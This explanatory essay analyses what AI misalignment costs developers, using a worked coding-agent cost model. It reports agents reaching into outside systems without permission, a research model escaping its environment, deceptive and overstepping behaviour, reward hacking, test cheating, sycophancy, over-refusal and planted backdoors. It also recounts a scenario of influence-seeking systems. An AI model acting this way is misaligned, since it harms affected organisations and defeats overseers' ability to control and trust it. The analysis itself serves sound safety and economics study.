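Herrmann and colleagues point out that reach could in principle make up for outright hostility. If the worst option available to Bob is better than the best one available to Alice, she should delegate to him even if he tries to harm her as much as he can. But reach can also give an agent much worse options.

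A developer faces this choice whenever it considers giving an agent new permissions. Suppose that if the coding agent could change customers' live systems directly, a good task would be worth $120 instead of $100, but a faulty one would cost $3,000 instead of $600. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the average return per task would rise from $96.50 to $104.40. At 5%, it would fall from $65 to a loss of $36. The permission is worth granting only if the fault rate is below about 0.8%, so an agent that is well worth using to write code may still be far too unreliable to install it.

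A developer could find out whether a partly misaligned system is worth using by trying it. Herrmann and colleagues describe a procedure where the principal sometimes delegates and sometimes doesn't, records the results, and gradually settles on whichever works better. They note that this is less useful as the stakes rise. For example, a developer can learn from fifty faulty date-handling functions, but may not get a second chance after the agent deletes a customer's records.

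### Whether more capable agents cost more

All of these thresholds apply to an agent with fixed abilities, but developers keep releasing more capable agents. If the losses grow in proportion to the benefits, the successors of an agent worth using today will be worth even more. If the losses grow faster than the benefits, the successors will eventually not be worth using.

*What failure looks like*, a much-debated essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes AI making people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, but not much better at goals like actually preventing it. People correct the proxies for a while, but eventually the systems become too complicated to correct. In the second part of the scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. These perform well in training because good performance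 is a way to gain influence, and testing them for trustworthy behaviour gives them a reason to look trustworthy. They could remain useful until a crisis in which many of them fail at once and people cannot recover. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, and he said in the comments that he thought people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe.

The economist Robin Hanson thought this conflicted with decades of research on agency. An agency rent is the extra reward an agent can get because the principal and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) suggested that rents and losses roughly scale with the activity, so someone who gets twice as much out of their agents also loses about twice as much to them. Economists had found many things that make agency problems worse, including hidden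 actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. They had not found that smarter agents make them worse, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

If losses in the coding example were proportional, an agent able to do 2,000 tasks a month with the same 5% fault rate would lose $70,000 out of $200,000, which is still 35%. The developer's return would double to $130,000. Greater capability would make the agent not worth using only if the fault rate rose or each fault became more expensive relative to the price of a task.

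Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, replied with a list of real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya removed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. One reader objected that the list proves little without a comparison to adult rulers, because if advisers overthrew them just as often, the gap in ability wasn't the cause. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about courts. In the published version of *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

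Part of the dispute turned out to be a misunderstanding. Christiano later explained that he expected AI systems to earn ordinary agency rents, not unusually large ones, and people to become richer in absolute terms, as Americans may when China grows. He worried that the systems would accumulate influence and eventually come into conflict with people. Research on agency can help estimate how much an agent gains from a job, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with those gains. If Christiano is right, a developer's accounts could look healthy throughout, because each task would pay for itself and the harm would come from the influence the systems had accumulated.

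Hanson's argument applies more directly to a system that does serious damage while doing its work. But most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. An AI accident typically involves an action nobody thought of, so such a model can't be used to show that accidents are unlikely. Models in which the agent reasons better than the principal are also rare. Hanson responded that one can criticise any theory for its assumptions, and that ordinary employers overlook things too. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

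Marklund and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to leave its principal worse off. Hanson said in 2019 that he could not find this kind of result. A simpler reason to doubt proportional losses is that a more capable agent has more ways to do a task, including ways its developer would have forbidden. In METR's speed test, o3 found the stored answer instead of writing fast code. A model less able to find that answer would have had to write the code.

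However, the evidence is mixed, since the stronger models in SpecBench had smaller gaps. When a developer switches to a more capable agent, the fault rate could therefore rise or fall. If the developer also gives the new agent wider permissions, the threshold may fall even as the fault rate improves.

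## What misaligned behaviour has cost AI developers in practice

The coding example assumes that each faulty task costs the developer $600, but the costs that AI companies have reported are rarely so easy to count. They are mostly withdrawn or withheld products, stopped or repeated training, reassigned staff, and trouble with courts and regulators. Most date from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic agents got into other organisations' computers without permission.

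### Products withdrawn or held back

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with nearly everything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. People often give good ratings to answers that agree with them, so the ratings were a poor measure of helpfulness. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

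This mistake probably did OpenAI little damage, because it could restore an older version of the model. It lost the work that had gone into the update, a few days of good service and some of its users' trust.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its best model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive, meaning that it did not always tell users honestly what it had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that it was also more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. This combination is bad for a developer's finances because when an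 agent oversteps and hides it, customers can't undo the damage until someone finds it.

The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI kept the underlying base model to build later versions of GPT-6, so it did not lose everything it had spent on the model. Its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation for high-volume work such as processing invoices. OpenAI's loss was therefore the extra income that a better flagship would have earned during the delay, plus the cost of further training.

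### Overstepping and giving up

Jain warned that training a model to be more cautious, so that it doesn't overstep, can make it lazy. She described the problem as finding the right line between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A coding agent that lacks access to a file it needs can lose the developer money by looking for a way around the restriction, or by giving up on a job that it could have finished by asking for permission.

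In the coding example, suppose the developer trains the agent to hand a task back whenever it can't find a proper way to pass the tests. A task handed back earns nothing but causes no later costs. The developer saves $600 each time the agent hands back a task it would have delivered with a fault, and loses $100 each time it hands back one it would have done properly. The developer therefore gains if the agent hands back fewer than six good tasks for every fault it avoids. If faults fall from 50 a month to 20 and the agent hands back 170 good tasks, the return rises from $65,000 to $66,000. If it hands back 190, the return falls to $64,000.

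How persistent an agent should be depends on how much its faults cost the developer. If a fault led to only $100 of later expense, avoiding it would be worth losing just one good task, and the developer would want a much more persistent agent.

Overstepping and laziness can occur together, though. Mother Jones describes laziness as taking shortcuts to an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job, which also fairly describes what o3 did in METR's speed test. An agent that games a test is both overstepping and being lazy, so a developer who stops that behaviour addresses both problems. This sort of laziness is itself misalignment, since the agent can do the job properly.

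### Lost training time

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, as a result, it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting for more secure computers. (OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.) OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

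Part of that cost arose because OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. A developer would want stronger security for such a model even if it behaved perfectly, because somebody might steal or misuse it.

OpenAI stopped training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI attributed the pause to a different incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use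 of its most capable models on 1 October. It had spent some of the pause using teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences, and they found several that were previously unknown.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar cases, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside firm. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with rules for scoring them). Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

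It is debatable how much of this counts as a cost of misalignment. The models were working without their usual safeguards so that the testers could see what they were capable of, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security as well as of alignment. It thought the models might have explained away signs that they were attacking real systems, and that they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its later prospectus for investors, Anthropic put more of the blame on the test setup, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

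The harm required both a reckless model and a badly sealed test. A well-sealed test would have prevented all of it, and the model would have done little harm if it had stopped when it noticed real systems. Since preventing either failure would have avoided nearly the whole cost, there is no correct way to attribute a specific share of it, such as 40%, to misalignment.

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed training.

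In April, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and tasks that invited reward hacking. To see what such flaws could do, it later trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model was willing to attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own reward, while Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly. The freeze may therefore have prevented more expensive problems later, though the experiment can't show how much.

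The direct cost of the February rollback was small, by a rough estimate. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. If the discarded training used a tenth of that capacity, which is only a guess, three days of it cost about $15 million. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the same six months.

Delays that hold up a product can cost far more than the computing. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Its prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month in starting to train a new base model, but that delay isn't a cost of misalignment, because Anthropic was improving its protection against theft at the time. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training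 of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that at the end of November the company put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. Such standards usually cover misuse and theft as well as misalignment.

### Engineers and computers moved to other work

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. Its researchers rotated from training models to working on safeguards, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

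The move began in April, so it was not a result of the July incidents. Anthropic's stated reasons are that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers, the company was using many more autonomous agents internally, and its computer systems were growing quickly. Only the concern about its own agents has much to do with misalignment, and even a well-aligned agent needs some restrictions in case an outsider takes control of it.

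If an engineer costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, 150 of them cost about $19 million for three months. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so its loss was the features they would otherwise have built. Customers might have paid much more than $19 million for those features, or very little.

Extra monitoring is a more regular expense. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, though this varies a lot by type of work. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this expense grows with every additional agent the company runs.

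Agents can also divert computing capacity, using it for tasks its owner did not authorise. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, claimed in November that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. An owner whose agents divert capacity still pays for the computers but loses the work they would have done.

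### Courts, regulators and apologies

By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these incidents may have been minor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, found that agents had obtained none of its non-public information. In a more serious case in June, agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites and added files to a server. OpenAI apologised for this in September.

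The affected organisations also had costs, but these become costs to a developer only if someone makes it pay. In June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly releasing unsafe products. In September he asked the court to stop the company developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Such an order could cost OpenAI much more than a fine. But Uthmeier filed the suit itself before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to defend it anyway.

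Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had sent it a formal demand for information in October, covering consumer protection, privacy, safety and security. Axios had reported in September that the agency's wider inquiry into AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The incidents therefore didn't start the inquiry, though they probably gave regulators more to ask about. The Indian Express notes that the inquiry could still force Anthropic to change how it develops, tests or releases its models, which might raise its costs or delay launches.

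### When nobody knows what the model can do

Misalignment also makes it harder to tell how much a model is worth. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

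The gap is so large partly because of how METR calculates the figure. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the point where the curve drops to 50%. If a model often cheats on the longest tasks and those runs count as successes, the curve barely drops within the range that METR can test, and the 50% point lies far beyond that range. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and that includes the 270-hour figure. The lower figure isn't a pure measure of ability either, because when a model cheats on a task, the test doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly.

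A company that relied on the higher figure when deciding whether to give the model a 40-hour job might pay for a week of work that only appeared to be finished. The developer could be misled in the same way when setting a price or deciding whether another month of training was worthwhile. In the coding example, all 1,000 tasks pass the tests, so a developer that relied on the test results would overestimate the agent's return by more than half, at $100,000 a month instead of $65,000. It might also reject an honest competitor that passed the tests on only 960 tasks but did all of those correctly.

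### Revenue rose anyway

If misaligned behaviour were very expensive, one might expect the companies' sales to have suffered. They grew quickly instead. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter of the Hugging Face attack and of both training pauses. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), that was nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% over the same quarter, to around $17 billion. (The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals.)

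Some evidence suggests that misaligned behaviour may have slowed developers' revenue growth. Anthropic's growth fell sharply in the months when it was dealing with the incidents, from more than 140% in the quarter before. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. The flat period began just as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

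Little can be concluded from that coincidence. Growth of 140% in a quarter is hard to repeat, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again by the end of the year. Bloomberg credits OpenAI's strong third quarter to competitive new models, steep price cuts and more useful agents, any of which could also have affected Anthropic's sales. The revenue figures are uncertain too. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the $50 billion later reported for the same time.

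The growth doesn't show that misalignment was cheap either. The most serious incidents happened while the companies were testing or training their models, and customers who were satisfied with their agents had little reason to leave. Revenue and incidents may also rise together as agents become more capable, even if each incident is expensive.

A substantial loss could easily go unnoticed in figures like these. If a two-week halt in training delayed all of OpenAI's later progress by two weeks while its revenue was growing by 50% a quarter, revenue in any later quarter would be about 6% lower than without the halt. In a $10 billion quarter, that is roughly $600 million, far more than the computing cost of any of these pauses. Growth in the quarter when the delay took effect would still be around 41%, and an outsider could not tell that it would otherwise have been 50%. The true effect could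 also be close to zero if researchers used the time well or the company had other improvements ready to sell.

The companies' decisions give a better idea of the size of the problem than their sales do. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it knew that it might lose customers to a competitor by holding the model back. Its managers must have thought that releasing it would be worse, given the risk of lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged reputation, and their own concern about harm. They may have been wrong, and an outsider can't separate the commercial reasons from the moral ones.

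The ordinary losses are even harder to see. A company has to explain why it cancelled a flagship model, but it doesn't announce that an agent ignored leap years in a customer's payroll program. If one task in twenty goes wrong this way, the refunds, repairs and lower prices could cost more than all the pauses of 2026, and hardly any of that cost would appear in incident reports.

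## What it costs to make a model better aligned

A developer can retrain a model to reduce losses such as those from the leap-year faults. The alignment tax is the capability, speed or money the developer gives up to do so. For example, training the coding agent not to game tests might also make it slower or worse at programming. Control spending, such as hiring people to review the agent's code, is separate because it leaves the model unchanged.

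Making a model better aligned can cost the developer money in two ways. The developer pays for the training, and any ability the model loses makes its work less valuable. The lost ability can cost far more than the training, because the developer pays for the training once but a weaker model earns less on every task.

### How much training is worth buying

As with supervision, the developer should keep paying for training until the last dollar of cost saves one dollar of loss. In the coding example, a faulty task leaves the developer $700 worse off than a good one, so each percentage point off the fault rate saves $7,000 a month. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% saves $28,000:

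| Fault rate | Income from good tasks | Later cost of faults | Monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 × $100 = $95,000 | 50 × $600 = $30,000 | $65,000 |
| 1% | 990 × $100 = $99,000 | 10 × $600 = $6,000 | $93,000 |

Suppose that each halving of the fault rate costs $5,000 a month. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% takes a little over two halvings and costs about $11,600 a month, which is well worth paying. Reaching 0.5% would cost another $5,000 and save only $3,500. The best rate to aim for is very close to 1%.

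A developer with more customers should go further. If the agent did 10,000 tasks a month and the training cost the same, each halving would save ten times as much, and the best fault rate would be about 0.1%. (Rivals who skip the cost may still push a developer to stop earlier.)

Lost ability changes the sum. Suppose the training also makes good work less valuable, perhaps because the code runs more slowly. The most that the developer should accept is the fall that brings its return back to $65,000. If *v* is the new value of a successful task, then

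*990 × v − $6,000 = $65,000*

which makes *v* about $71.70. The developer would therefore accept a fall of up to 28% in the value of each successful task. In general,

*largest acceptable fall = cut in fault rate × (price of a task + later cost of a fault) ÷ (price of a task × (1 − new fault rate))*

This leaves out the price of the training. If the training costs $11,600 a month, the limit drops to 17%. The limit also depends on how much faults cost. If each fault led to only $100 of later expense, the developer should accept a fall of no more than 8%, even if the training were free.

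A weaker agent might instead fail the tests more often and earn nothing on those tasks. If 1% of the tasks it delivers are faulty, a delivered task returns $93 on average, so it would have to deliver at least 699 of the 1,000, a fall of about 30%, to match the old return.

### The first evidence

In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a set of models it made by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings. The people OpenAI paid to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model costs far less to run, so for a developer selling answers to customers, the alignment training saved more than it cost.

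Alignment training still made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some public language benchmarks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts that OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in more of the original kind of training. A developer should care most about how well a model does the work customers pay for, and benchmarks may be a poor guide to that.

Early research also suggested that alignment training reduces performance less in larger models. In one set of experiments that Canale cites, training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

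Canale then measured how much training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters needed to reach a fixed standard. The amount hardly changed with size for false answers, but for risky dispositions that the models stated when asked, a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. The result for sycophancy was inconclusive. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

In the same experiments, Canale planted a backdoor in the models, a bad behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples. General safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five sizes. The $5,000 per halving in the coding example is therefore plausible only for faults the developer has already found. Unknown kinds of fault might survive any amount of training.

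### Reasoning lost to safety training

Most recent measurements are of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Researchers usually call the tax on these models a "safety tax" because the training teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Teaching a coding agent not to game its tests is a different task, so the tax could be larger or smaller.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the data had a short, fixed passage of reasoning before each refusal. The other, taken from a dataset called SafeChain, had long passages. The model's average score on three maths and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% before the training to 56.3% with the long passages and 32.5% with the short ones. The 32.5% is below the 40.8% that the underlying language model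 scored before it was trained to reason.

The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips. At $4 an hour per chip, it cost less than $10, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost ability.

The long passages reduced the model's ability less than the short ones did, but they also improved its safety less. The model originally gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions, and this fell to 31% with the long passages and to under 1% with the short ones. Because the safety gains differ, the two losses in ability are not directly comparable. Canale's remedy is to compare the ability lost at a fixed level of safety, which most studies do not do.

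Much of the reasoning ability that models lose in safety training may be lost because the training examples often come from a different model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having a smaller model, s1.1-7B, restate the examples in its own words before they trained it on them. With a dataset of short refusals, the original examples cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, but the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7%. The rewritten examples led to a slightly lower average safety score, 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting recovered 21 points of the reasoning score on a second dataset but only 3 on a third.

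Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure instead. Training moves a model's parameters in small steps, and each step has a direction. Their method calculates a step *s* that improves safety and a step *r* that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes from *s* the part that points against *r*:

*corrected step = s − (s · r ÷ |r|²) × r, whenever s · r is negative*

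For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−2, 3), the corrected step is (0, 3). The model still moves towards safety but no longer backwards on reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate, because a step of any real size can still do some harm to reasoning.

Two models became much safer with little change in their average score on five benchmarks. The model with 7 billion parameters went from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the one with 14 billion rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the smaller model fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss that would worry the developer of a coding agent. The larger model improved slightly on the same benchmark, so some of the smaller model's loss may be due to chance.

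| Model and training | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% | down 49% |
| s1.1-32B, long reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% | down 11% |
| s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% | down 68% |
| s1.1-7B, short refusals in its own words | 57.8% | 48.7% | down 16% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, corrected steps | 65.5% | 64.8% | down 1% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, corrected steps | 73.4% | 73.8% | up 1% |

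The last column gives each change as a share of the starting score. The studies used different benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a row. If the number of tasks the coding agent could finish fell in the same proportion, and the training cut its fault rate to 1%, the developer should accept every result in the table except the two from short refusals in their original form. Both assumptions are generous, since none of these studies measured gamed tests.

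A loss of general ability no longer looks inevitable when a model is trained to be better aligned, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as such and reports that the known remedies still leave a slight loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this loss, or "tax", as the score before training minus the score after, so the tax is negative when a model improves.

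*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) offers a possible example. It compares training computer-operating agents on ordinary tasks with training them on a mixture that includes examples of handling risks. For the same number of training steps, the mixture raised the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, from 49.0% to 53.2%. It also raised the share of attacks the agent avoided from 6.7% to 13.0%, which is still very low. The added examples showed how to finish a harmless task when a safe route was available, so they taught the agent something about doing the work as well as avoiding danger. Adding more examples of refusal did not have the same benefit.

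### Refusing harmless work

Safety training can also make a model refuse work it should accept, much as training against overstepping can make an agent do too little. Sun and colleagues tested this with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their starting model wrongly refused about 5% of them, and three earlier kinds of safety training raised that rate to between 35% and 65%. After SafeChain training the rate was only 2%, but the model was much less safe than with the other methods. Their own method resulted in a rate of 22% when the training included harmless examples and 48% when it didn't.

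These benchmarks contain only difficult cases, so the cost to a developer depends on how many of its customers' requests resemble them. Suppose one coding task in ten looks suspicious, perhaps because it involves passwords, and the agent refuses 22% of those. At a fault rate of 1%, the developer loses 22 tasks a month, worth about $2,000. A developer whose customers are all security firms might lose 220 tasks, worth over $20,000, which would cancel most of the $28,000 gained from fewer faults.

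Customers often can't see whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 protein-design requests to 19 models and found refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%. Anthropic's models refused far more often than most. Nearly all of these refusals cited safety policy in a few standard forms, so Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the service customers use to reach the models rather than to the models' parameters. If that is right, the business lost to these refusals is a cost of control, and Anthropic could recover some of it by adjusting a filter, without retraining the models.

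Refusing often is also an unreliable sign that a model is safe. Grok 4.20 was the best of the 19 models at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, although six others refused more often.

### Side effects on other values

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measures how far a model's other values shift when somebody tries to change one of them. The "tax" is this shift, not money or lost ability. Four models judged actions in everyday social situations on a five-point scale, before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken a value such as security or hedonism. The data cover 56 specific values in ten broad groups.

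For each pair of groups, Chen and Shen calculated whether the judgements shifted together from one situation to the next. The more they shifted together, the higher the tax, whether or not the changes were welcome. When Chen and Shen used two examples to make models favour security, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved towards it by similar amounts (0.07 and 0.08), but the tax was 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

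To convert such a score into dollars, a developer must know which changes its customers would mind. An agent that became more careful about security but less willing to try unusual solutions might please a bank and annoy a games company. The developer would miss the second change if it tested only for the first.

### When training on the right objective backfires

These costs all arise when developers train a model towards something new. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training can also go wrong when the developer knows exactly what the user wants and writes it into the objective.

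The main example is a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Suppose missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to make errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much during training. The alternative is to train the program without these weights, so that it estimates plain probabilities, and apply the weights to its estimates afterwards.

Autor and colleagues trained the program five times with the user's weights and five times without them, applying the weights afterwards. They judged both versions by those weights. The average weighted loss, where lower is better, was 0.805 with the weights in training and 0.749 with them applied afterwards. Every run trained without the weights had a lower loss than every run trained with them. Classification utility, a score for the final diagnoses where higher is better, rose from 0.292 to 0.309 when the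 weights were applied afterwards instead.

The same pattern in weighted loss appeared for three other lung and heart conditions and for two sets of everyday images. The effect on final decisions was often tiny or absent, because a better probability does not always change the diagnosis. The weights were still necessary, since a program that never used them at all did worse than one trained on them.

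Autor and colleagues explain this by treating the program like an employee who must put effort into learning. It has two jobs, to learn what distinguishes the X-rays and to choose what to report. The weights give the right incentive for the choice but weaken the incentive to learn. If the true chance of pneumonia is *q*, the best report under 99-to-1 weights is

*99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)*

With the weights, the program's best report is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. Since these reports are nearly the same, the program gains little by learning to tell the X-rays apart. Without the weights, the best reports are 10% and 50%, and confusing the two X-rays carries a much larger penalty.

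This problem would disappear if the program could learn everything possible from the X-rays, because both methods would then give the same diagnoses. Autor and colleagues also acknowledge that weighted training might work better where learning is very easy. Their experiments show that the weights did harm, but do not directly measure the incentive to learn. Very few of the X-rays show pneumonia, so heavy weights make the training depend on a small number of images, which could also explain the harm.

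The coding agent's developer could face the same choice. It could penalise faulty code six times as heavily as it rewards good code, to match the $600 cost of a fault and the $100 gain from good code. Or it could train the agent to estimate the chance that its code is faulty, and have it deliver the code only when that chance is below the 14.3% delegation threshold. Autor and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether the second method would also work better for a coding agent, but it would be easier to adjust. If the cost of a fault later fell to $100, the developer could raise the threshold to 50% without retraining the agent.

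## Testing a model before release

When a developer finishes training a new version of its coding agent, the developer doesn't know the new version's fault rate. It can release the model and find out from customers, or run an evaluation first. An evaluation doesn't improve the model, so it is worth paying for only if the result might change the developer's decision. The evaluation's value is the extra return from deciding with the result instead of without it.

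Suppose a candidate model has an 80% chance of being good, with a fault rate of 1%, and a 20% chance of being bad, with a fault rate of 21%. A good model returns $93,000 a month and a bad one loses $47,000. If the developer releases the model untested, the average return is

*0.8 × $93,000 − 0.2 × $47,000 = $65,000*

With a perfect test, the developer would release only good models and earn nothing when the model was bad. The average return would be $74,400, so the test would add $9,400 a month, which is the most any test could be worth in this example.

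Real tests miss some bad models and reject some good ones. If the developer always obeys the result,

*gain from testing = share of bad models caught × $9,400 − share of good models rejected × $74,400*

| Test | Bad models caught | Good models rejected | Average return | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $65,000 | – |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $74,400 | $9,400 |
| Fairly good | 70% | 5% | $67,860 | $2,860 |
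| Weak | 30% | 5% | $64,100 | −$900 |

The developer is better off ignoring the weak test, because a model that fails it still has a 40% chance of being good and would return $9,000 a month on average if released. The test is therefore worth nothing. A test that rejects 5% of good models has to catch about 40% of bad ones before the developer should act on the result.

These figures assume that the developer has nothing else to sell. If it has an older model that returns $40,000 a month, rejecting a good candidate costs less and avoiding a bad one saves more. The fairly good test then adds about $10,100, and even the weak one adds $3,100. OpenAI had an older model to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

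The value of a test also depends on how long a bad model would stay on sale. If the developer noticed the faults and withdrew the model within a month, the fairly good test would save $6,580 once, but rejecting 5% of good models would cost $44,640 over a year. The developer would then do better to release the model and watch it closely, unless a month of faults could do irreversible damage.

A small test can work well. Suppose a programmer carefully checks 20 finished tasks, and the developer rejects the model if two or more are faulty. This test catches 94% of bad models, rejects fewer than 2% of good ones and is worth about $7,600 a month. At two hours a task and $100 an hour, it has a one-time cost of $4,000. But it works only if the programmer recognises every fault and the model does the same quality of work in the test as for customers.

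### Models that behave differently in tests

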